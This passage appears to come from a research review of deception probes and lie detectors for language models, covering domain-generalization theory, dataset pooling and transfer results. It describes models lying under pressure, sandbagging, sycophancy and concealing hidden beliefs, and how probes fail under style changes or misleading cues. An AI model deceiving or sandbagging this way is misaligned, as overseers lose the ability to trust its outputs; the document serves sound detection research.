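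Damaged labels did more harm than damaged images. Wang and colleagues distorted a random 70% of the webcam images and gave a random 70% of them arbitrary labels. With 30% of the target labels available, this source lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. When they distorted every image but left the labels alone, it raised accuracy by 6.5 points. Random labels differ from conflicting definitions, but both weaken the link between inputs and labels. A team short of time should therefore probably check a new source's labels before its style.

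### Choosing among many sources

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, prove that an algorithm cannot always work out from the data which of many sources to use, even if the same rule is best in every source. When labels are nearly free of noise, pooling everything is close to optimal. With noisier labels, no algorithm given only the examples can guarantee results as good as those of an algorithm that is also given a ranking of the sources by closeness to the target.

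Their proof mixes a few good sources, whose labels are always right, with a much larger number of noisy ones. Each source is small, so by chance some noisy sources contain only wrong labels. These look exactly as consistent as the good sources and can outnumber them. Hanneke and Xu (2026) show in *When More Data Doesn't Help* that the impossibility holds for datasets of any size, even though noisy sources like these could be identified if each had more data.

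Neither theorem should worry a team with six datasets. Hanneke and Xu's construction still needs a number of sources that grows exponentially with the size of each one. Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that an algorithm can do much better when at most a fixed fraction of the sources, such as half, are far from the target. In practice, a ranking of the sources is enough for near-optimal pooling, and someone who knows how each dataset was made may be able to supply a rough one.

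Each target needs its own ranking of sources, because one dataset can help with another without the reverse being true. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure how well a source transfers to a target with a number ρ, where n source examples are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target examples, up to constant factors. If ρ is 2, then 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 target examples. ρ can change when the source and target are swapped. For example, a dataset of varied lies may cover the situations in a narrow sycophancy dataset, which covers few of the situations in the varied one.

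### The number of domains

For unseen domains, there is no target data to weigh against the source. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, treat the domains themselves as random draws from a population. Nature first picks a domain and then picks examples within it, and the learner wants a low average error on the next domain. For the type of classifier they study, the gap between the average loss in training and the expected loss on a new domain is, in the simplest case, at most about

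a √(log N / n) + b / √N

where N is the number of domains, n is the number of examples in each, and a and b are constants. Collecting more examples in the same domains shrinks only the first term. With six domains, halving the second term takes 18 more. A small number of domains therefore limits training, as it limits testing, however many examples each one has.

A low average error can hide failures in some domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) sets a stricter goal, an error below some threshold in almost every domain, seen or unseen. It assumes that at least one rule meets a slightly lower threshold in every domain. The number of domains a learner must see then depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which is the size of the largest group of domains where, for any subset of the group, some rule does well on that subset and badly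 on the rest. If such a group is large, success on some of its domains is no evidence about the others.

The guarantee is weak for linear probes. The domain shattering dimension is at most proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. A linear probe with 8,192 weights and a constant has a VC dimension of 8,193, so in the worst case a team might need thousands of domains. If all the domains are similar enough, the domain shattering dimension is 1 and the team needs only a handful. Real collections of lies presumably fall somewhere in between, but the theory doesn't show where. It also assumes that a good universal rule exists, which is disputed for lie detection.

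### How averaging dilutes a probe

A small example shows how pooling affects a linear probe when domains share only part of the signal. Suppose each domain has two useful features, one shared with every other domain and one private. The shared feature's average is 1 higher for lies than for honest answers in every domain. The private feature's average is 2 higher for lies in its own domain and the same for lies and honest answers elsewhere. Each feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probe's weight on each feature is the difference between its average for lies and its average for honest answers, and there are enough examples to measure these averages exactly.

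A probe trained on k domains of equal size gives the shared feature a weight of 1. Each private feature gets a weight of only 2/k, because it separates lies from honest answers in just one of the k domains. In a seen domain, the average scores of lies and honest answers differ by 1 × 1 + (2/k) × 2 = 1 + 4/k. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(1² + k(2/k)²) = √(1 + 4/k). Dividing the first by the second gives the separation in units of noise:

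seen domains: √(1 + 4/k)

unseen domains: 1 / √(1 + 4/k)

In an unseen domain, only the shared feature contributes to the difference, but the private features of the training domains still add noise. For normally distributed scores, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column repeats the calculation without the shared feature, which makes the separation in seen domains 2/√k.

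| Domains pooled | AUROC, seen | AUROC, unseen | AUROC, seen, no shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Each added domain lowers the probe's score in the domains it already covered and raises it in unseen domains. Both scores approach 0.76, the score of the shared feature alone. Compared with a specialist, the six-domain probe scores 0.12 lower in the specialist's own domain and 0.09 higher in an unseen one, so two teams could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same probe.

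A better training method would not remove the conflict. No linear probe that weights the private features of all seen domains equally can beat these scores in those domains. A probe that ignored the private features would score 0.76 everywhere, which is higher than these scores in unseen domains but lower in seen ones. Domain generalization algorithms search for roughly this kind of probe.

A pooled probe can do well on the domains it was trained on even if they share no common signal. In the last column, where there is no shared feature, a probe trained on two domains still has an AUROC of 0.84 in both, and one trained on six has 0.72, but each would score 0.50 in an unseen domain. A leave-one-source-out test can show whether the domains share a feature. With six domains, each probe trains on five, and it would score 0.70 on the sixth if there is a shared feature and 0.50 if there isn't.

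These figures assume unlimited data, which favours the specialist. If examples are so scarce that noise in the weights dominates, the separation in a seen domain is proportional to √k × (1 + 4/k). That expression equals 5 for one domain, falls to 4 for four domains and returns to 5 at sixteen. So even with very little data, pooling improves detection in a seen domain of this example only with more than sixteen domains. If the shared feature were stronger or the private one weaker, fewer domains would be enough.

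A model that can recognise the domain avoids the trade-off in domains it was trained on. It can give the sycophancy feature full weight on sycophantic answers and ignore it elsewhere, which restores the specialist's 0.94 in every domain. A neural network can do this, as can a set of specialists with a classifier that chooses among them, but a linear probe can't because its weight on one feature cannot depend on the value of another.

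In unseen domains, recognition helps only if the right rule can be worked out from the inputs. Blanchard, Lee and Scott's classifier takes in both the example and the whole collection of unlabelled examples from the same domain. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, a longer treatment by Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), states that the ideal classifier of this kind matches the best specialist in every domain, without any labels from it, provided that the right rule is a function of how the domain's inputs are distributed. The example above meets this condition. If half the answers in a new domain are lies, the private feature that matters there has a variance of 2, while the other private features have a variance of 1. It also tends to be high when the shared feature is high, so a classifier could find it with enough unlabelled answers. The condition fails under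 label conflict, when two domains have the same inputs but different right labels.

The first experiment with this method found little benefit. Blanchard and colleagues trained it to identify one type of white blood cell in blood samples, treating each patient as a domain, with 10 patients for training and 25 for testing. The method misclassified 2.29% of cells, compared with 2.32% for simple pooling. Patients may differ too little for adaptation to matter, in which case we can't infer from this result whether it helps with domains as different as chess and flattery.

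### Misleading cues in hospital data

Recognising the source can also hurt performance when the source becomes a misleading cue for the label. Two studies of hospital data, neither involving a language model, measured how often adding a source makes performance worse.

Compton and colleagues used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine labels, such as pneumonia. For every label, they trained one neural network on images from one hospital and another on images from two. They tested both networks on new images from the same two hospitals and scored each network by its lowest accuracy in any of four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

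These conditions favour pooling because the added images came from one of the hospitals in the test. Even so, adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and labels (43%). When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images constant, the share rose to 51%. As in the pooling inequality, part of the benefit of a second source comes from having more data.

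The pattern of errors suggested that the networks were relying on the hospital as a misleading cue. A network that does this should become more accurate for the groups where the cue is right (sick patients at the hospital with more disease, and healthy patients at the other) and less accurate for the other two. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases. The hospital was also easy to detect, since a network could tell two of the hospitals from the other two 99.6% of the time from just the central eight-by-eight pixels of an image. Networks that Compton and colleagues had trained only to recognise disease also encoded the hospital almost perfectly, including hospitals missing from their training data.

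Some of the loss may have come from badly placed thresholds rather than worse ranking. The diseases were rare, with pneumonia in only 1% to 7% of images, and worst-group accuracy started very low, at a median of 16% for pneumonia. Adding a hospital with little disease makes a network predict disease less often everywhere, which lowers its accuracy on sick patients even if it ranks images as well as before. Consistent with this, the harm tended to be greatest when the added hospital had much less of the disease than the first. Zech and colleagues (2018), whose earlier study Compton and colleagues discuss, found that training on two hospitals improved average accuracy and AUROC on a mixed test set. This is compatible with the harm to the worst group, because average accuracy or pooled AUROC can rise while one group gets worse.

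Compton and colleagues tried to fix this by balancing the data. They discarded images, mostly of healthy patients, until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45, but only 33 of those also beat training on a single hospital's data. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded data.

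Apart from losing data, balancing can fail because the hospital, though uninformative about the disease overall, may still be informative once the network has seen the image. Suppose disease makes an image one step brighter, and so does the scanner at hospital B. In a balanced pool, an image one step brighter than normal shows either a sick patient from hospital A or a healthy one from hospital B. For these images, the hospital determines whether the patient is sick, even though half the patients at each hospital are sick. A network that can identify the hospital with certainty can correct for the scanner, but one that can only guess will make errors that depend on the mix of hospitals. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result to this effect. They also observe that balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the networks' features identified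 the hospital least reliably (93% of the time, compared with 99% for other labels).

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) ask which data source a team should add. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. Adding the same hospital's data could help predictions at one hospital and hurt them at another. With logistic regression, data from one hospital (number 443 in the paper) raised the AUROC by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another. That loss is too small to mean much, because 5% to 10% of patients died at most of these hospitals, which leaves only 20 to 40 deaths in a test set.

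To predict a source's effect before training on it, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the source's patients from the target's, much as Ben-David and colleagues had done with product reviews. They used the classifier's average output on the source's patients as a measure of distance, which was near 0.5 for similar hospitals and near 1 for very different ones. A model trained at one hospital tended to do worse at the other as this distance increased, but the correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with performance.

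A guide this weak can still help choose among many candidates. For one target hospital, a model trained on local data alone had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three nearest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. Adding a random mixture of the others did not change the local-only score. Shen and colleagues show this comparison for only two hospitals. For the second, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three most distant hospitals, which fits the common view that larger models make better use of mismatched data.

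The same method may work less well for safety datasets because they are often easy to tell apart, as Fomin found with datasets of prompts, so most pairs would get a distance near 1. Labels are another difficulty, because the builders of safety datasets often disagree about what counts as a lie or as harm. Shen and colleagues found that the correlation barely changed when they gave their classifier the outcomes as well as the patients' records, but hospitals agree on which patients have died.

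## Deception probes trained on several kinds of lie

A linear probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on others, so an obvious remedy is to train on several kinds. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how well probes transfer between six datasets on Llama 3.3 70B. Five of the datasets come from Liars' Bench and contain answers the model wrote itself, and the sixth uses the instruction pairs described earlier. Probes trained on a single dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five. In 6 of the 30 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the probe ranked honest answers above lies more often than the reverse.

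Probes on smaller models can do worse. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-play, insider-trading or sandbagging answers had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on their own dataset but only 0.468 on the other two. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on sandbagging in all five models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had collected the answers from Llama 3.3 70B, so the small models were only processing another model's lies. The formats also differed, with free dialogue for role-play and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging. On Llama 3.2 3B, averaging activations over the last four tokens instead of the whole answer raised the AUROC from 0.22 to 0.58. Poor transfer may therefore be due as much to format as to the kind of lie.

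Transfer scores can also overstate how well probes detect lies. In *Rift* (2026), probes on a model with 1.5 billion parameters transferred perfectly between lies about three subjects, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But every lie followed the same "fiction game" prompt and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so a probe could get a perfect score just by distinguishing the prompts.

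*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studies why probes transfer poorly between kinds of lie in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It attributes the failure to the models representing different kinds of lie along different directions, and rejects the explanation that a probe reads the wrong layer for the new kind of lie. It also finds that the performance of probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the mean AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles missing from training.

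The same paper rejects the idea of a single deception direction because a probe restricted to one component of the activations reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more components recovered the signal. This result shows that the signal is spread over several components, but it does not rule out a single direction that combines them. An ordinary linear probe also combines all the activations into a single direction, and such probes were nearly perfect on clean data.

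### Training on all the kinds at once

Ying and colleagues built datasets that make transfer easier to interpret. Five of them contain true and false statements, each of a different type: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical (the boiling point of water), logical, fictional (who carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical (whether an action is wrong). The ethical set has about 4,000 examples and each of the others about 1,200. The statements appear as the model's own replies.

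Two more datasets are harder. For *sycophantic lying*, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who prefers a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest example, the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish them by detecting agreement.

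For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements then count as lies, because the user expects false ones. Calling them lies is unusual, since the model may believe them, but this setup separates what is true from what the user expects.

On Llama 3.3 70B, each domain's probe scored above 0.95 on new examples from that domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For example, a definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But the truth-type probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the truth types, as one might expect, since their training labels reverse literal truth.

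Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all of these datasets plus existing tests of insider trading, sandbagging and role-play. It performed about as well in each domain as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They computed the AUROC within each domain, so the probe could not have scored well just by telling the datasets apart. This is good evidence that one linear probe can detect many kinds of lie when trained on them.

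Ying and colleagues' five-fold cross-validation tested the probe only on domains included in its training data, so the result doesn't show whether the probe can detect new kinds of lie. They warn that novel kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

How well probes trained on other truth types detect sycophancy also depends on the language model's training. Probes trained on four truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B, before its training as a chatbot, and 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. A set of probe training domains that covers a model's lies may therefore be too narrow after the model is trained further.

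### Why some probes transfer and others don't

Ying and colleagues found that cosine similarity is often a misleading way to compare two probes. It is 1 if their weight vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The activations have 8,192 entries but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions, so the weight vectors can differ in the thousands of other directions with almost no effect on the probes' scores.

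Their alternative, *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, gives more weight to the directions in which the activations vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on domains A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Suppose the activations have only two entries, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The plain cosine similarity is −0.80, which suggests the probes are nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis version is 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mostly on the first entry.

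Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis version of cosine similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain version. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the Mahalanobis version's R² never fell below 0.95, while the plain version's fell as low as 0.01.

The term w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores on the test data. This helps explain the close fit. If probe B separates lies from honest answers almost perfectly in its own domain, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will usually separate them too.

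This also limits the measure's practical use. To compute it, a team needs a probe trained on the target domain, and therefore labelled examples from that domain. A team with those examples could instead measure how well probe A ranks them. The similarity helps explain why transfer fails, but it cannot replace a test on a new kind of lie.

### Is there a general direction?

Ying and colleagues conclude from the joint probe's success that language models have domain-general truth directions. In one sense they do, because the joint probe is a single direction that works in every domain tested. But its success doesn't show that the model uses one common signal for falsehood, since the probe may be adding up unrelated signals, as in the averaging example in the previous section.

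The large differences in Ying and colleagues' data make this quite possible. Suppose a model has three unrelated features: one for the five truth types, one for sycophancy and one for inverted expectations. Each separates lies from honest answers by four standard deviations in its own domain, so a specialist probe has an AUROC of 0.998. A probe that sums the three features separates them by 4/√3, or 2.3 standard deviations, which still gives an AUROC of 0.95 in all three domains.

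AUROC also understates the loss in performance from such a compromise. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the specialist in this example would catch 95% of lies and the combined probe 49%.

The transfer between truth types is better evidence for shared signals, because a probe trained only on definitions can't have learned a separate signal for empirical facts. Ying and colleagues also looked for shared and specific signals by erasing information from the activations.

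In one experiment, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. They found five mutually perpendicular directions that all worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. Each direction could again be a sum of unrelated signals. They then also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on individual domains. Most of these probes still worked well in their own domain but were near chance in the others, so part of the signal is specific to a domain.

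In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one truth type, then retrained probes on the other types. These probes remained nearly perfect in their own domains, which would be impossible if all types depended on one common signal. They fell to chance on the erased type, and transfer among the remaining types survived in some cases and failed in others, as one would expect if different groups of domains share different signals. When the researchers fitted a simple model of such overlaps to the results, most of the signal fell in directions shared by three to six domains.

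Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect what a model says. They shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along each direction and measured the difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model. However, the effects are small, and testing on factual questions favours directions learned from facts. A detector can also use a signal that accompanies lying without causing it.

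### Generic and targeted instructions

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should match probes to the kinds of deception they fear most, instead of looking for a universal detector. They compared generic probes with targeted ones but never trained a probe on a pool of different deception datasets, so their conclusion answers a different question from Ying and colleagues' seemingly opposite result.

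They began with 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the tokens, the set of facts, and the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions. The wording explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

Such shares depend on which options the researchers try. All the fact sets consisted of short factual statements, so the 2.5% shows only that the topic of the training data matters little. The instructions determine which kind of deception a probe learns from, such as concealment or bluffing. The layer can also matter far more in particular cases. On a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, Al Zami and colleagues found that an instruction-pair probe scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer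 40.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table compares the default instructions with the targeted instructions that worked best on each dataset.

| Test dataset | Default instructions | Best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
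| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe for all ten datasets had a mean of 0.721, so choosing a different probe for each dataset seems to add another 0.076. But Natarajan and colleagues had more information when they chose the targeted probes. They had seen every probe's results on the test data, whereas they chose the single probe using 150 examples from only three of the datasets.

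Picking the best of 16 results exaggerates the gain. If all 16 probes were equally good and their AUROCs had independent errors of 0.03, the top scorer would appear about 0.05 better than average. The actual bias is probably smaller, because probes tested on the same examples tend to make similar errors. When Natarajan and colleagues selected a probe using half of a dataset, that probe came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. So the differences between probes are partly real, although the rankings were much less stable on some datasets.

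A team can only choose this way if it has labelled lies of the kind it wants to catch, and it would do better to train an ordinary specialist on them. Natarajan and colleagues trained such specialists on 80% of each dataset, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Targeted instructions are most useful to a team that can describe a kind of lie but has no examples of it.

In a test closer to that situation, Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, using different wording from the training instructions, and checked whether the matching probe did best. The matching probe beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected from random rankings. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but unreliably. The test was also fairly easy, because instructions produced the deception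 both here and in training, while a model under pressure may lie without being told to.

### Truth and obedience

In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, but it truthfully admits that Boeing knew about a software problem. The default probe flags this admission as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

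von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this idea on a range of earlier probes. They asked a model for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then supplied either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes ranked the obedient wrong answers as more truthful than the disobedient right ones, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. In most training data, a model that lies is also breaking a rule, so the probes had apparently learned disobedience as a misleading cue.

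More data of the same kind did not fix this. The probe trained on the most data, almost 130,000 responses, scored 0.03. Von Klinski and colleagues instead pooled simple facts on three topics in three formats: plain statements, negated statements, and questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. In the last format, following the instructions means stating a falsehood, so the cue no longer predicts the label.

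Their probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, as expected, since they designed the training data to remove this cue. In a harder test, the model plays an invented character, such as a flat-earther, and gives both true and false answers under the same persona instructions. The new probe scored 0.976 on this test, while a similar probe, trained on two of the three topics and without the wrong-answer questions, scored 0.885. Adding a few examples that remove a misleading cue can therefore improve a pool more than adding many that leave it intact.

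A team could not simply add this approach to Ying and colleagues' pool, however, because the labels conflict. If a model states a falsehood after being instructed to be dishonest, von Klinski and colleagues label the statement a lie. The expectation-inverted dataset labels it honest, because the user expected a falsehood. The instruction-pair recipe labels everything after the deceptive instruction as deceptive, even true statements. A team has to decide which kind of deception it wants to detect before it pools the data.

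### What different lies share

Both main papers allow for both shared and specific signals. Natarajan and colleagues found that several of their generated datasets were easy for many probes, and they acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a general intent to deceive. They also correlated the scores of their 16 targeted probes, which is essentially the same comparison as Mahalanobis cosine similarity, and found four groups. One group contained the probes for six kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85, and another contained only the probe for counterfeiting.

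In a leave-one-source-out test, Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five of their six datasets together and tested them on the sixth, where they averaged 0.850. Probes trained on only one other dataset averaged 0.732, though some of the improvement may come from having more examples. Probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on reached 0.983. So part of the signal can be learned from other kinds of lie, and the rest comes from features specific to each dataset, which may include quirks of how it was built.

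Much of the shortfall came from the dataset of false denials of knowledge, and without it the average rose to 0.915. Even a good score on this dataset can mislead, because the model denies knowing something in nearly all the lies but only a minority of the honest answers. Checking only whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916.

Some of the shared signal may already be present in a single dataset, where an ordinary probe overlooks it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B that used only a small, well-chosen set of activation components performed almost as well on the target data as probes trained on it. The right components are hard to choose. When a language model chose them by reading examples that activated them strongly or weakly, it closed 78% of the gap to the best choice on insider trading but only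 25% on sandbagging. Pooling is another way to make a probe favour such components. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on 28 families of falsehoods kept improving on unseen tasks as the training set grew.

Adding variety does not always help. Al Zami and colleagues also built probes without labelled lies, by subtracting a model's average activations when it played honest characters from its average activations when it played deceptive ones. They asked the characters 150 questions from ten families, which differed in topic, format and the kind of manipulation involved. Using all the questions gave a mean AUROC of 0.881 on five deception datasets, compared with 0.911 for the best single family. This is a demanding comparison, because a team would not know in advance which of the ten families was best. But 30 extra questions of the original kind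 also did at least as well as 30 varied ones (0.904 against a median of 0.890), so variety brought no benefit here.

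## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lie they never saw

Leaving out one dataset of six is a fairly easy test, since one of the other five may resemble it. Hopkins and colleagues left out half the kinds of lie at once. They also fine-tuned the language model itself to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, instead of fitting a linear probe to its activations.

### Training on half the kinds of lie

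The dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families across 12 settings. Many earlier detectors were trained on lies that someone had written for the model. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that this was why those detectors transferred poorly, so they mostly collected lies that models produced themselves under pressure. Some settings use factual questions from MASK, a public honesty benchmark. In one example, a model playing a family's publicist denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when the user asks plainly. Other settings involve sycophancy or sandbagging, as when the model deliberately fails a chess puzzle to stay under a rating limit. In a setting that tests unfaithful reasoning, worked examples teach the model that a starred option is always correct. The model then picks a wrong option because it is starred, and its explanation never mentions the star.

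Hopkins and colleagues built the detectors by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model read a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?" and answered with one letter. Each training half had about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. If lies and non-lies were balanced overall but not within each setting, the detectors could still have relied on the setting as a misleading cue.

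AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but stopped improving between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. Further passes over the data did not close the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Combining datasets to make the training data more diverse did not help with unseen lies either. The 0.70 to 0.75 also partly reflects what the model could do before training. Gemma 3 27B had already scored between 0.46 and 0.80 when Hopkins and colleagues asked it about the transcripts, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question.

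Detectors transferred much better than average between some pairs of settings. Those trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. A detector trained on a setting where the model denies an ability involving ASCII text also worked on chess sandbagging. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

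Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. But they did not measure surface similarity, and their explanation fits poorly for one pair, the factual lies and the role-play. Both draw on MASK, and their published examples look much alike. In one, the model speaks for a family with a reputation to protect, and in the other, for a drug company. If only surface form mattered, there should be some transfer between the two.

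### Asking a larger model instead

A team that cannot train a detector for unseen lies can ask a strong language model to read the transcript. Qwen3-235B, with no training for the task, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Models also did better when asked about another AI's conduct than about their own. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may avoid breaking character during a role-play, and that asking in the third person takes it out of the role.

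These scores probably overstate how well the prompted models detect lies. In the debate settings, the system prompt tells the model to lie, and any reader with the full transcript can see that instruction. The final labels also came from a prompted model, GPT-5, which read the transcripts along with extra information about how each example arose. Two language models may agree about which answers look like lies without either having access to what the model that gave those answers believed. Hopkins and colleagues also tried fine-tuning larger models such as Qwen3-235B, but the results were inconclusive, partly because the model already did so well without fine-tuning that it had little room to improve. Their negative result therefore applies to models that were weak lie detectors before training.

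### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues offer three reasons why the detectors did not learn a general concept of lying. One is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If whatever makes it choose the starred option never reaches the process that writes the explanation, the model is making up a plausible reason, not concealing the real one. Training it to confess would then mean training it to report something it has no access to. In support of this, even detectors trained on the unfaithful reasoning missed some of it.

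They also suspect that some of the labelled lies are reflexes. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it because of how the question is framed, without intending to mislead. The labels were least stable in self-sycophancy, where this seems most likely. Self-sycophancy tests whether a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own, and GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels there.

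The third reason is that the prompt may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson could hold different beliefs while in that role. A detector trained on such data would learn to detect the change of context.

If the second or third explanation is right, some of the labels are wrong. If a random share e of the examples labelled as lies are honest, and the same share of those labelled honest are lies, even a perfect detector can only reach an AUROC of 1 − e. Explaining the result on unseen lies this way would take an error rate of about 25%, which would limit AUROC to 0.75. But the detectors scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, so random errors cannot have affected much more than 5% of those labels on average. Label errors could still explain the failure if they follow a pattern within each setting, such as counting every change of answer as a lie.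 A detector can learn such a pattern and score well until the setting changes.

The evidence on label quality is thin. Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 from five candidate judges because it agreed most often with a human annotator, but that annotator labelled only ten examples in most categories and five in another. GPT-5 matched all ten labels for sycophancy and six of ten for lies in games. The study also used LoRA, which may generalise differently from full fine-tuning, and fine-tuned models from only one family. Splitting a dozen settings in half leaves only about six unseen ones, so any average over them depends heavily on whether sandbagging is included.

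### Other benchmarks and larger models

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Cooney and colleagues report that two earlier types of detector performed near chance in many of its settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests pooling directly on four of the benchmark's datasets. The researchers trained linear probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. One probe used all three kinds of lie, three others used one kind each, and a fifth used the benchmark's standard training data without DolusChat.

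The probe trained on the mixture was never the best of the five on any of the four datasets at either layer tested. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if all five training sets were equally good, a given one would still win none of eight independent comparisons about 17% of the time. All three kinds of lie also came from one source with one format, so mixing them varied the type of lie but not the style of the conversation.

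Cooney and colleagues asked whether lies become easier to detect in more capable models. They had 31 open models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, answer trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They then tested four detectors:

- a language model that reads the subject model's written reasoning;
- a probe trained on the instruction pairs described earlier;
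- a "did you lie?" probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes or no to that question;
- a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For their second test, Cooney and colleagues used 13 models that they had fine-tuned to keep a secret. One kind of model assumes that its user is a woman and picks feminine word forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only the lies in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. The table compares medians for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.50 is chance.

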